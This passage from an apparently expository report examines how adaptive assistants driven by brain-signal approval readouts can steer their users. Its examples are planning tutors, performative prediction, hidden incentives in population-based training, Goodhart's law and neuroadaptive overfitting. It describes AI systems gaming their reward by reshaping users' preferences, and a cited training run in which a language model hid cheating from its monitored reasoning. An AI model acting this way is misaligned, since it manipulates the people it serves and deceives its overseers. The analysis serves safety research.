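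A proper test would follow people for weeks with an unchanging decoder. Each participant would have a partner in a comparison group who received the same help at the same moments, regardless of the partner's own brain activity. Without such a group, researchers could not conclude from a correlation between help and high readouts that the help had trained the signal, since help also evokes approval. No published experiment appears to have done this with the irregular help of an everyday assistant. The 2016 cursor experiment was not designed to follow its participants' brain responses over weeks. On present evidence, conditioning is plausible for a tutor or music player that reacts within seconds, many times an hour, and much less plausible for software that orders groceries.

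## When an assistant gains by changing the signal it follows

An AI tutor that answers within seconds, many times an hour, could plausibly train its user's brain signals. Suppose a statistics student has asked such a tutor for hints rather than full solutions, and a headband produces an approval readout after every answer. Depending on how the program uses the readout, the tutor may train her signal by accident, or it may get a better score by training it.

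A *fixed-rule assistant* follows a rule that never changes, such as "after a readout below 0.4, make the next answer easier". It may condition the student by accident, since an easier answer follows each low readout. But the program does not track this effect and would behave the same way without it.

A *refitting assistant* retrains its decoder, say every week, on the latest recordings. If the student's brain responses have shifted, the new decoder fits the shifted responses, the assistant acts on the new readouts, and the responses may shift again. Each refit optimizes the decoder's fit to existing recordings, regardless of whether the decoder will make next week's recordings easier to read.

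A *planning assistant* picks the answers that it predicts will produce the largest sum of future readouts. If an answer raises later readouts by changing the student, the increase counts in that answer's favor. Of the three designs, only the planning assistant has an incentive to shape its user, in the sense that shaping her raises the sum it uses to choose answers. None of the three needs to intend anything. The planning assistant can shape the student even if nobody programmed it to influence her and it has no concept of influence.

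### How the planning horizon changes the choice

Say that hints, which the student asked for, get a readout of 0.6 every time. Full solutions get only 0.4 at first, but each use adds 0.05 to the next readout. The totals develop like this:

| Rounds | Hints every time | Solutions every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.25 |

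An assistant that plans eight rounds ahead gives hints. If it plans ten rounds ahead, it gives solutions from the first round, even though the student asked for hints and each of the first four solutions scores worse than a hint would. Those four solutions score 0.5 less in total than hints would, and the assistant makes up the difference by the ninth round. A plan with *k* solutions scores 0.025*k*(*k* − 9) more than the all-hints plan, which is negative below nine solutions and positive above nine, so the best plan is either all hints or all solutions.

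Many learning programs have no fixed horizon and instead count a readout one round from now at a fraction γ of its value, a readout two rounds from now at γ², and so on. If readouts cannot go above 1, solutions yield the higher total once γ exceeds about 0.81. Designers commonly choose values of 0.9 or more, because a tutor that considers only the next answer cannot plan a course.

Only the horizon changes between versions of the example, while the student and the readouts stay the same. A five-round test of the two kinds of answer would find that hints score better and would miss the problem.

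An assistant with a short horizon can still produce the same outcome. Suppose a program picks the kind of answer with the higher latest readout, but tries the other kind one time in ten to keep its estimates current. After about 60 rounds it has given six solutions, the sixth has scored 0.65, and it switches to solutions for good. The program never planned to change the student, but its occasional trials changed her enough that solutions scored higher.

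The example assumes that readouts rise with use, which no experiment has yet shown for an everyday assistant. To learn about this rise, the planning assistant would also need data that include long runs of solutions. The numbers don't show whether the student comes to prefer solutions or only her signal changes, a distinction that models of changing reward functions are meant to capture, but the planning assistant makes the same choice in both cases.

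### Predictions that change what they predict

The refitting assistant's situation falls under the machine learning theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a video platform that predicts a visitor will like a video, displays it prominently and so makes a click more likely. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when a navigation service reports an empty road and drivers fill it. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that at least one forecast will still come true after publication if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast.

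The modern version replaces the single forecast with a model that has adjustable parameters θ. A function called the distribution map, D(θ), gives the distribution of the data once that model is in use. Suppose a decoder has one parameter, θ, which is its estimate of the average strength of an approving brain response. Without the assistant, the response averages 10 units. Once the assistant acts on the decoder's output, each unit of θ adds half a unit, so the average becomes 10 + 0.5θ.

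The first fit gives θ = 10. The assistant starts work, and the response rises to 15. The next fit gives 15, which pushes the response to 17.5, and the following fits approach 20. The process stops at 20 because a decoder fitted to 20 produces responses that average 20. Such a model is *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model would do better on the data this one produces. The student's response has doubled, although no step was designed to strengthen it, and the decoder looks perfectly calibrated. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data never conflict with the model.

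Refitting does not always settle down. In this example, it does if a one-unit change in θ moves the average response by less than one unit. The general theorem sets a similar limit on how sensitive the data may be to the model, and it also requires the loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors) to be suitably curved.

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible error after people have responded to it. Suppose that a higher θ also makes the responses more uniform, with a variance of 50 − θ. At the stable point of 20, the mean squared error is 30. At 22, the responses average 21, so the decoder is off by 1, but the variance is only 28 and the mean squared error is 29. A refitting assistant would not stay at 22, because refitting to the data there gives 21 and later fits lead back to 20. An assistant that minimizes error after the user has responded would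 set θ to 22 and keep it there.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model now in use:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is the error on today's data, and reducing it is *learning*. The bracket is the change in error from moving the data, and reducing it is *steering*. Going from 20 to 22 raises the first part from 30 to 34 and makes the bracket −5. A planning assistant can steer as well as learn, whereas a refitting assistant can only learn. The planning assistant will therefore accept a worse fit to the person as she is now if she becomes easier to predict.

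Good accuracy is weak evidence that a decoder has not influenced its user. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

In the basic theory, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. But some trained changes in the brain last for months. Newer versions of the theory fit brains better. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers data that depend on the whole history of deployed models, and *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) covers environments that also change for reasons unrelated to the model, as a student's brain does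 when she sleeps badly or changes courses.

### How a short-sighted learner can start to steer

A refitting assistant can start to behave like a planning assistant even if nobody changes what it optimizes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed how this can happen in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm's behavior causes in its own input data. They call an incentive *present* if a behavior would improve performance, *hidden* if the learning method would not pick up that behavior, and *revealed* if it would. A refitting assistant would be more accurate if its user became more predictable, so an incentive to make the user more predictable is present, but ordinary refitting keeps it hidden.

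In the first of two small tests, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round but removes a source of error in the next.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, and cooperating always adds a full point to the next. A program that cooperates forever averages 0 per round, and one that defects forever averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it is giving up current reward for future reward despite its settings.

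Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second learning process that supervises the first. The main one they used, population-based training, runs many copies of a learner in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the settings. Large populations often failed the tests. Each copy was still short-sighted, but those that happened to improve their own future conditions scored better and so were copied more.

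Cooperation also occurred without the outer loop. A standard method called Q-learning, also set to value only immediate reward, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it tended to be cooperating when the rewards from earlier cooperation arrived, and it attributed those rewards to the current move.

Companies run outer loops too. If the tutor's maker tested 20 versions of a refitting assistant and kept those with the highest readouts after a month, it would select for versions that had changed their users in ways that raised the readouts. This could happen without any engineer noticing, and no version's code would contain any planning.

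Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. With population-based training, the recommender learned faster and predicted clicks more accurately, but users' interests also drifted earlier and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so less accurate ones apparently could not exploit their influence on users. A possible remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, largely worked in the two small tests but not in this simulation.

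The simulation shows that the choice of training method can increase the drift while measured performance stays the same. It cannot show how easily real people change, because the researchers wrote the drift into it.

In later work, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue that recommenders trained over long horizons have a direct incentive, rather than a hidden one, to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They propose estimating such shifts before a system goes live, using a model of how users change that is trained on past interactions. They also suggest judging the shifts against how users would have changed without the system's interference.

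### Decoder settings that change what people do

The evidence so far comes from mathematics and simulations. Experiments with people show that an adaptive machine's settings can change human behavior in predictable ways, but none of these experiments used a passive brain signal.

The most relevant study comes from the University of Washington, where Maneeshika Madduri worked with Amy Orsborn and Samuel Burden. *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Madduri, 2024) describes how 14 people followed a moving target with a cursor they controlled through 64 electrodes on the forearm. The electrodes recorded muscle activity, which a decoder converted into cursor velocity. During each five-minute trial, the decoder updated every 20 seconds while the person learned to use it. The researchers varied how fast the decoder adapted, how heavily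 its formula penalized large weights, and which weights it started with.

They modeled the situation as a game, in which each side's best choice depends on what the other does. In the simplest version, the user multiplies the target position τ by a gain *E* to produce muscle activity, and the decoder multiplies that activity by a gain *D* to move the cursor. Tracking is perfect when *D* × *E* = 1. Both sides try to keep the tracking error small, and each also pays for its own effort:

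User's cost = (τ − *DE*τ)² + λ_E *E*²

Decoder's cost = (τ − *DE*τ)² + λ_D *D*²

Setting the slopes of both costs to zero gives the points where neither side can lower its cost by changing its own gain. At any such point where the cursor moves, *E*/*D* = √(λ_D/λ_E). Quadrupling the decoder's penalty therefore doubles the user's gain relative to the decoder's. If τ is 1 and both penalties start at 0.01, quadrupling λ_D raises the user's gain by about 40%, while *DE* falls only from 0.99 to 0.98. Someone who looked only at the tracking would hardly notice that the user was working much harder.

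The experiment largely confirmed this. With the higher penalty, the decoder's weights shrank and users' effort increased, while tracking improved about equally in both conditions. Effort rose less than the model predicted because people also let the cursor move more slowly. Some mainly adjusted their effort, some mainly accepted a different speed, and others did both. Decoders that adapted quickly made tracking worse. People also changed their own behavior less with these decoders, perhaps because the decoder changed too fast to follow. The starting weights had no clear effect on performance and only a subtle effect on the user-decoder combinations that emerged.

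The team published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Burden suggests in *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) that a rehabilitation device could draw out movements that a therapist would find hard to explain. Waggoner objects in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (2026) that the data describe the user and decoder together and do not isolate how the user adapted.

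Part of this carries over to brain signals, because neurons also adapt to decoders. *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control* found that neural activity adapted to a constant decoder and settled into a stable pattern, and that learning occurred even with a shuffled decoder. This is the fixed-rule case, in which only the brain adapts. When researchers rotate the link between neurons and cursor, much as in the monkey experiments described earlier, the brain can compensate within tens to hundreds of trials, according to *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces*. Another review, *Biosignal-based co-adaptive user-machine interfaces for motor control* (Madduri, Burden and Orsborn, 2023), cites evidence that the amount of decoder adaptation in a brain–computer interface affects how much the user's neural activity changes.

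The specific numbers probably do not apply to other interfaces. Madduri notes that fast decoders work well in many implanted interfaces, possibly because their users have more experience, and that "effort" has no obvious meaning when no muscle is involved. An approval readout differs even more, because the people or animals in all these experiments were trying to control something and could see how well they were doing, while the student with the headband is trying to learn statistics.

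### Experiments in which the machine had its own goal

In Madduri's experiment, the user and decoder both benefited from good tracking. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) studied what happens when a machine's goal differs from the person's. Participants moved a mouse or touched a screen to make a bar as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their action and on a hidden action by the machine, which was minimizing a different quantity. The machine adapted in a different way in each of three experiments, which had 20 participants each.

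Game theory has several predictions for where such play will end. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own action. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads and chooses its action knowing how the other will reply. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each side correctly predicts how the other responds to it and gives its best reply. In a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, one side commits to a *rule* for responding, designed so that the other's best reply produces the outcome the first side prefers.

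| How the machine adapted | Where play moved | Who gained from the move |
|---|---|---|
| It adjusted its action during play, at seven different speeds | From the Nash equilibrium at the slowest speed to a human-led Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest | The person |
| It estimated how the person responded and chose its best rule in reply | Toward the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | The person, at the machine's expense |
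| It tried slightly different rules and kept moving in the direction that lowered its own cost | To the machine's best possible outcome | The machine, at the person's expense |

The last method resembles a planning assistant. After each pair of trials, the machine compared how well two rules had served its own goal once the person had adjusted to them. It never estimated what the person wanted. The participants kept making nearly the best choices available to them, but the machine's rule determined which choices were best. Predicting the participants' responses did not by itself harm them, since the machine that estimated those responses left them better off.

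The researchers assigned both sides' goals, and the participants' goal stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows that a simple algorithm can steer what people do. It does not show whether one could also change what they want or the brain signals they produce.

### When users want to be shaped

Many engineers regard mutual adaptation as the way to make brain–computer interfaces usable. In an EEG study that Madduri and colleagues cite, 22% of 168 beginners could not control the interface efficiently even though the decoder adapted to them, possibly because they could not produce the signals it needed. A better decoder cannot help such people unless they also learn. Leaving all the learning to the user does not work well either, because people give up on devices that take long to master. People abandon more than 40% of upper-limb prostheses, partly because they are hard to use. Decoders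 that change gradually have helped people master interfaces that were too difficult at first.

In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) describe how they trained two men with severe spinal cord injuries to steer an avatar in a brain-controlled racing game at the Cybathlon, a competition for users of assistive technology. They worked on the decoder, the users' skills and the game together, and credit this combination for the competition results. The training was meant to change the men's brain signals, and both had agreed to this.

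Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that, under their assumptions, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best fixed decoder combined with the best user learning. In practice nobody knows that decoder in advance, and finding it requires predicting how the user will learn. An earlier simulation in *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces* (Merel, Fox and colleagues, 2013) produced better results with a decoder that anticipated changes in the user. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, cites models in which the best decoder is the one that supports stable, easily learned control, even if another is more accurate on recorded data.

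A decoder that anticipates the user's learning is planning to shape the user, but toward a goal that the user shares and that someone can measure without the decoder, such as the distance between cursor and target. The tutor's planning assistant also anticipates changes in the student, but its goal is the readout itself. If the readout rises while she learns less statistics, the assistant's score does not reflect the loss. A long planning horizon is useful in the first case and harmful in the second, so the horizon alone does not distinguish wanted from unwanted shaping.

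Krueger and colleagues make a similar distinction. A collision warning changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts, which is welcome because the goal is fewer crashes. But when a recommender makes its readers more predictable, the change only improves its accuracy score.

Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, turns this idea into a test. The term *neuroadaptive overfitting* describes an assistant that adapts over time so that a short-term measure improves while a lasting goal, chosen in advance, suffers:

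Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0

For the tutor, *P* could be the approval readout, and *G* the student's score on new problems with the tutor switched off. To test whether the assistance is responsible, Nagarajan would keep the decoded brain activity the same and vary only what the assistant does with it. Nagarajan does not count ease or speed against an assistant. Fast help reduces fatigue and makes home use practical, and some users will reasonably prefer it to finer control. Nagarajan reserves slow assistance that asks for confirmation first for uncertain or high-stakes decisions. The proposal has no experimental results yet.

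The definition also has a gap because it covers only assistants whose behavior changes over time. It deliberately excludes assistants that follow fixed rules, even one that makes its user steadily more irritable. From the user's point of view, such an assistant needs the same test of what happens to *G*.

The test works best when the goal does not change. A student who asked for hints in September may want solutions by November because the tutor wore her down, or because she found she learns more from worked examples. Krueger and colleagues warn against treating every change in preference as damage. They generally favor an assistant with no incentive to change its user's preferences over one with an incentive to preserve them. A tutor rewarded for preserving the student's preference for hints would have an incentive to withhold a good argument for worked examples.

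## When the decoded signal rises and the user's goal is not served

A user asks the household assistant to help them eat less sugar. Three months later, the average approval readout has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, but the user eats more sugar than before. This is a *proxy failure*, in which the readout improves without progress toward the goal it was meant to track.

One possible cause is a decoder that gives high scores to brain states that have little to do with approval, such as drowsiness. But the decoder may also be correctly detecting that the user enjoys each dessert, even though the sugar adds up. Better decoding would solve only the first problem.

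### Goodhart's law in the household

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with reformulating the law and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, which often occur together.

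*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, so whatever scores highest probably owes part of its score to luck. Suppose the assistant serves 100 dinners, and the user's liking and the decoder's noise each have a standard deviation of one point. The top-scoring dinner will score about 3.5 points above average, but the user will like it only about 1.8 points more than average. A perfect measure would have picked a dinner they liked about 2.5 points more than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can shrink high scores to realistic ones. That corrects the assistant's expectations but doesn't help it find the dinner the user would have liked more.

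The damage depends on how large the rare errors are. Suppose one of the 100 dinners is very chewy, and the electrical activity of the jaw muscles adds ten points to its score. That dinner will almost always win, although it is no better than average, so the search gains the user nothing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal; in the strong form, it harms the goal. The paper proves that which form occurs depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails, where very large errors are not too rare, favor the strong form.

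In *extremal* Goodhart, the search for high scores reaches a range where the score no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Suppose the user's enjoyment of music at intensity *i* is *i* − *i*²/4, and the decoder's training songs all had intensities between 0 and 1. A straight line fits well in that range, so the decoder learns that more intense music is better. Enjoyment peaks at an intensity of 2 and falls to zero at 4, while the readout keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to an oversimplified model, as here, or to a real change of regime, as when the wind exceeds what a wind gauge can register. *Embedded Agency* considers this form harder to anticipate than the regressional one, since nothing looks wrong until the system leaves the familiar range.

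*Causal* Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For the headband, the link runs from the goal to the brain state, then to the recording and the readout. An assistant that dims the lights and plays slow music before it proposes a meal plan acts on the brain state directly. If relaxed users have tended to approve in the past, the readout rises even though the plan is no better. Conditioning the user to produce the approving response would have the same effect. A software update that scores all activity higher would change only the readout. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a learned scoring program may come to reward length and get longer answers of the same quality. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes measurements of a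 similar effect from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning, terms related to cheating became 61% rarer in that reasoning, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with a different goal. A dessert company that knew how the assistant worked could find a jingle that reliably triggers the approving brain response and play it in its advertisements. Users could also learn to produce the readout on purpose. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example, possibly a legend, of people in India who bred cobras after British authorities offered a reward for dead ones. A planning assistant can also be the adversary, because its maker wants satisfied customers but the program optimizes the sum of future readouts. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward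 Model Overoptimization*, its results probably do not capture this form because the models tested were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately, and the results might not hold for stronger models.

Researchers can measure how noisy a readout is from ordinary test data. The extremal, causal and adversarial forms of Goodhart's law appear only when something pushes the readout upward, and nobody can directly observe which of a person's mental states produced the rise.

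### A simulated participant

That obstacle is especially serious in decoded neurofeedback, where the reward depends on how closely brain activity matches a learned pattern. A participant may reach the intended state, or a different one that the decoder also scores highly. In *DecNefLab*, Olza, Santana and Soto (2025) replaced the participant with a program whose internal states they could inspect.

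The program is a variational autoencoder, a generative model that learns to compress images into a few numbers and redraw them from those numbers. Olza and colleagues trained it on Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. Their model compresses each picture into two numbers, so every internal state is a point on a plane. In the notation used for the headband, that point is the brain state *z*, and the picture drawn from it is the recording *x*. A separate classifier serves as the decoder. The target class is "T-shirt", and the readout *p* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture shows a T-shirt.

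A run goes like this:

1. The simulated participant starts at some point on the plane, and the generative model draws the corresponding picture.
2. The classifier scores the picture. The participant receives the average of the last four scores, after a brief warm-up in which the feedback is always 0.5.
3. The participant moves to a random nearby point. Its steps tend to shrink when the score is high or rising and to grow when it is low or falling.
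4. If the score falls to three-quarters of the previous one or lower, the participant goes back to its previous point and tries again from there.
5. The loop continues for 500 steps.

Olza and colleagues ran four experiments, testing two classifiers with both real feedback and random numbers. One classifier was trained to tell T-shirts from trousers and the other to tell T-shirts from dresses. Each experiment had 1,000 trajectories, with ten runs from each of ten starting points in each of the ten classes. The starting points and random seeds were the same in all four experiments, so the differences between them had to come from the classifier or the feedback.

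The classifiers scored the same pictures very differently:

| | T-shirt or trousers | T-shirt or dress |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the two classes | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Score for a typical T-shirt | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Score for a typical picture of the other class | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Scores for five sample bags and shoes | 0.98, 0.92, 0.79, 0.98, 0.89 | 0.84, 0.52, 0.41, 0.63, 0.38 |

The trousers classifier scored some bags and shoes nearly as high as a T-shirt. The dress classifier gave the same five pictures an average of 0.56 instead of 0.91, a large improvement, though one still scored 0.84.

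With the trousers classifier, the readout rose in most runs, even when the participant started among the trousers. With random feedback it drifted toward chance level, so the real feedback caused the rise. An experimenter who saw only the readout would have called most of these sessions successful, but participants that started in low-scoring areas spread toward different high-scoring regions, with no preference for the one with the T-shirts. Those that started with high scores explored little, whatever their pictures showed.

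The dress classifier gave high scores in only a small region and discouraging scores almost everywhere else. This left fewer wrong places to end up, but the participant wandered chaotically and learned much less. Olza and colleagues point out that an experimenter would probably have labeled this participant unable to learn, even though the participant had done well with the trousers classifier. Some real people who seem unable to control their brain signals may also have had an unhelpful decoder or an unlucky start.

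### Why accuracy does not reveal how easy a decoder is to exploit

The more accurate classifier was also easier to exploit. Its accuracy of 0.96 was measured only on T-shirts and trousers, so its scores for the other eight classes did not affect that figure. A feedback loop moves toward high scores even outside the two tested classes, and how easily it can be misled depends on how many of the high-scoring states it can reach are wrong.

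In an extreme case, a classifier could recognize trousers perfectly and label everything else a T-shirt. Its accuracy on T-shirts and trousers would be 100%. But if the loop could reach all ten classes equally easily, eight of the nine high-scoring classes would be wrong.

The trousers classifier probably got part of the way there because its task was easy. A crude feature, the gap between the two legs, separates most trousers from T-shirts, bags and shoes. Dresses are harder to tell from T-shirts, which forces a classifier to use finer details. This does not mean that inaccurate decoders are safer in general. Olza and colleagues compared only two classifiers, and a classifier that guessed at random would offer no protection.

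An approval decoder has the same weakness. The 2016 cursor experiment trained its decoder on EEG responses to jumps toward a target and jumps well off course. The decoder was given no examples of EEG from people who were amused, sleepy or chewing, so its accuracy on cursor jumps doesn't show how it would score those states, which would occur every day in a home. Olza and colleagues also note that a mental state can look different in a recording when the stimulus that evoked it is absent, so even the intended state may score poorly during training.

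The simulation suggests that the brain's resistance to unfamiliar patterns of activity, which limited the monkeys and scanner participants described earlier, does not protect people from this kind of failure. The simulated participant never had to produce anything unusual, because bags and shoes were part of its normal repertoire. The high scores for them came from gaps in the classifier's training.

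People may still behave quite differently from the simulated participant, which has a two-dimensional mind, remembers very little and searches by random steps. It cannot change from one session to the next, so it has no equivalent of the lasting brain changes that neurofeedback is supposed to produce. Olza and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and that treating points on the plane as mental states is an assumption. They mapped the trajectories but did not count how many ended among the T-shirts, so the simulation does not provide a failure rate even for its own participant.

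There is also evidence that people can reach the intended state. Olza and colleagues recount a 2011 experiment by Kazuhisa Shibata and others, in which participants learned to produce brain activity associated with striped patches at a particular angle. The training improved their perception of that angle, which would be hard to explain if they had only found a flaw in the decoder. Testing their perception therefore provided a check that did not depend on the decoder. Most uses of an approval headband would have no such check unless someone separately measured whether the user's goal was being met, for instance by adding up the sugar on grocery receipts.

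### Error signals depend on what the user expects

A readout's meaning can also change without conditioning or any change to the decoder. Error-related potentials, brain responses that researchers have used to train robots, are an example. In *Errare machinale est*, Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) concluded from more than a decade of research that decoders can detect them after a single event. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* cites an experiment that looked for them while people judged a robot arm by purely subjective criteria, which is close to what a household assistant would need.

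But these responses reflect surprise as well as disapproval. According to a common view, the early part of the response reflects a mismatch between what the brain predicted and what happened, and unexpected errors produce larger responses. If so, the same mistake should produce a larger response when the assistant is usually good.

de Visser, Beatty and colleagues (2018), in *Learning From the Slips of Others*, tested this with algorithms that were right either 60% or 90% of the time. Participants saw an arrow on a screen, and the algorithm "chose" left or right by lighting up a small circle. Between blocks they did a version of the task themselves. The researchers told them that expert programmers had written two of the four algorithms and poor programmers the other two, but each pair contained one good and one bad performer. After each block with an algorithm, participants rated how much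 they trusted it. The analysis covered 19 people.

The early wave, called the observational error-related negativity, appeared when the algorithms made mistakes, but it was about the same for reliable and unreliable ones. A later wave, the observational error positivity, was larger for the reliable (90%) algorithms and in people who reported more trust. Researchers associate this later wave with attention to and awareness of errors. The stories about expert and poor programmers made no difference, so the participants' brains seem to have responded to the performance they had watched and not to what they had read.

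Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) ran a modified version of this experiment in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* and got a partly different result. As before, the early wave did not depend on the model's reliability, but this time neither did the error positivity. Instead, a still later wave, the late positive component, was larger for errors by the 90% model than for errors by the 60% model. In one of the 60% conditions, people with more trust showed a smaller late response, the reverse of the earlier correlation for the error positivity. Telling participants in advance about a bias in the model affected neither their brain responses nor their trust.

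In both experiments, a later part of the response grew when errors were rare, but it was a different part in each. Neither experiment found the effect in the early wave, where the theory gives the most reason to expect it. How much a readout shifts may therefore depend on the time window the decoder uses. The 2016 cursor decoder used the period from 50 to 450 milliseconds after each jump, which covers the early wave and probably the error positivity, but may miss much of a later component.

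Trust may also have the opposite effect. Stites and colleagues cite a study in which people responded less strongly to the outcomes of a gambling task when a friend was playing than when a stranger was. The study's researchers interpreted this as reduced monitoring in a trusting relationship. A user who has stopped watching the assistant closely could show weak error responses because they no longer notice the errors.

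Some invented numbers show how this could affect a readout. An assistant that is right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 actions. If the decoder catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the good actions, it produces 170 flags. Then the assistant gets worse and makes 400 mistakes in 1,000 actions. The user has come to expect mistakes, so the brain responses shrink and the decoder catches only half. It now produces 260 flags, an increase of about half, although mistakes have quadrupled. If the decoder's catch rate dropped below 27.5%, the worse assistant would receive fewer flags than the better one. Both experiments compared average responses, so it remains unknown how far the catch rate for individual errors would fall.

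The opposite problem can arise when an assistant improves. As its mistakes become rarer, each may produce a larger brain response, and a program that bases its penalty on the size of that response would penalize a rare mistake more than the same mistake made often, even if the user minds both equally. This could not have happened with Kim's robot arm, because the people whose responses were recorded never saw it improve.

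Recalibrating the decoder occasionally would help, but only if the new examples are not labeled using its old readouts. Otherwise it would learn from its own missed errors.

### Neuroadaptive overfitting

Even a readout that always tracks approval accurately can lead an assistant away from the user's goal. One example is Nagarajan's *neuroadaptive overfitting*, in which adaptive assistance improves a short-term measure *P* but harms a lasting goal *G* (Δ*P* > 0 while Δ*G* < 0). For the user who wants to eat less sugar, *P* could be the average approval readout and *G* the reduction in weekly sugar intake. Choosing *G* in advance matters because a study that measured ten outcomes and picked *G* afterwards would almost always find one that had worsened slightly by chance.

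The inequalities alone are not enough. The assistance must also be changing in response to brain signals, behavior, context or how readily the user accepts suggestions. And the harm has to come from the way the assistance works, at least in part, and not from decoder error alone. These conditions separate neuroadaptive overfitting from several similar problems:

| Problem | Example in the household | Where the fault lies |
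|---|---|---|
| Decoder error | Irritation at a barking dog lowers the readout, and the assistant cancels a salad the user wanted | The decoder |
| Over-assistance | From the first day, the assistant orders every meal without asking, and the user never learns to plan a week with less sugar | A fixed rule that does too much |
| Automation bias | The user stops checking the shopping list because it is usually right | The user's reliance on the machine |
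| Neuroadaptive overfitting | Desserts get quick approval, so the assistant offers them more often each week, and the user eats more sugar | The way the assistance adapts |

Neuroadaptive overfitting also differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely and then does badly on new data. It develops while a person uses the system, and the decoder may remain accurate throughout. Nagarajan compares it to sycophancy in language models, where training on human feedback can teach a model to favor answers people like over accurate ones.

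The short-term measure and the lasting goal depend on the application. A speech interface may become faster and more fluent while its sentences stray from what the user meant. A robot arm may complete more tasks while its user controls less of the movement. In rehabilitation, a device that makes an exercise easier may remove the effort and mistakes the patient would have learned from. A brain stimulator that adjusts itself to relieve symptoms today may reduce safety or longer-lasting benefit.

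The definition covers only some of the ways a readout can go wrong. It excludes the simulated participant that drifted toward bags and shoes, because the classifier was at fault and no assistance was adapting. It also excludes a readout that shifts only because the user now expects more mistakes. Real systems may combine these problems. An assistant that gradually learns that chewy food raises the readout exploits a flaw in the decoder, but its adaptation makes the flaw matter more each week. Nagarajan's wording allows for such mixed cases.

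Nobody has yet demonstrated neuroadaptive overfitting in an experiment. Nagarajan cites a 2026 comparison of brain-controlled robots in which more automation reduced workload and made the system easier to use, while control shared between person and machine better preserved reliability and the user's sense of agency, particularly when the decoding was uncertain. This supports the idea that more convenience can come with less control. But the study compared different levels of automation, so it is better evidence about over-assistance than about assistance that drifts over time. Madduri's experiment with muscle signals comes closer in one respect, because the decoder adapted during use and users' effort changed while their tracking hardly did. However, the researchers had set in advance the penalty that caused the extra effort, and the decoder did not learn to sacrifice users' effort for a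 better score.

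## When the user's preference changes along with the signal

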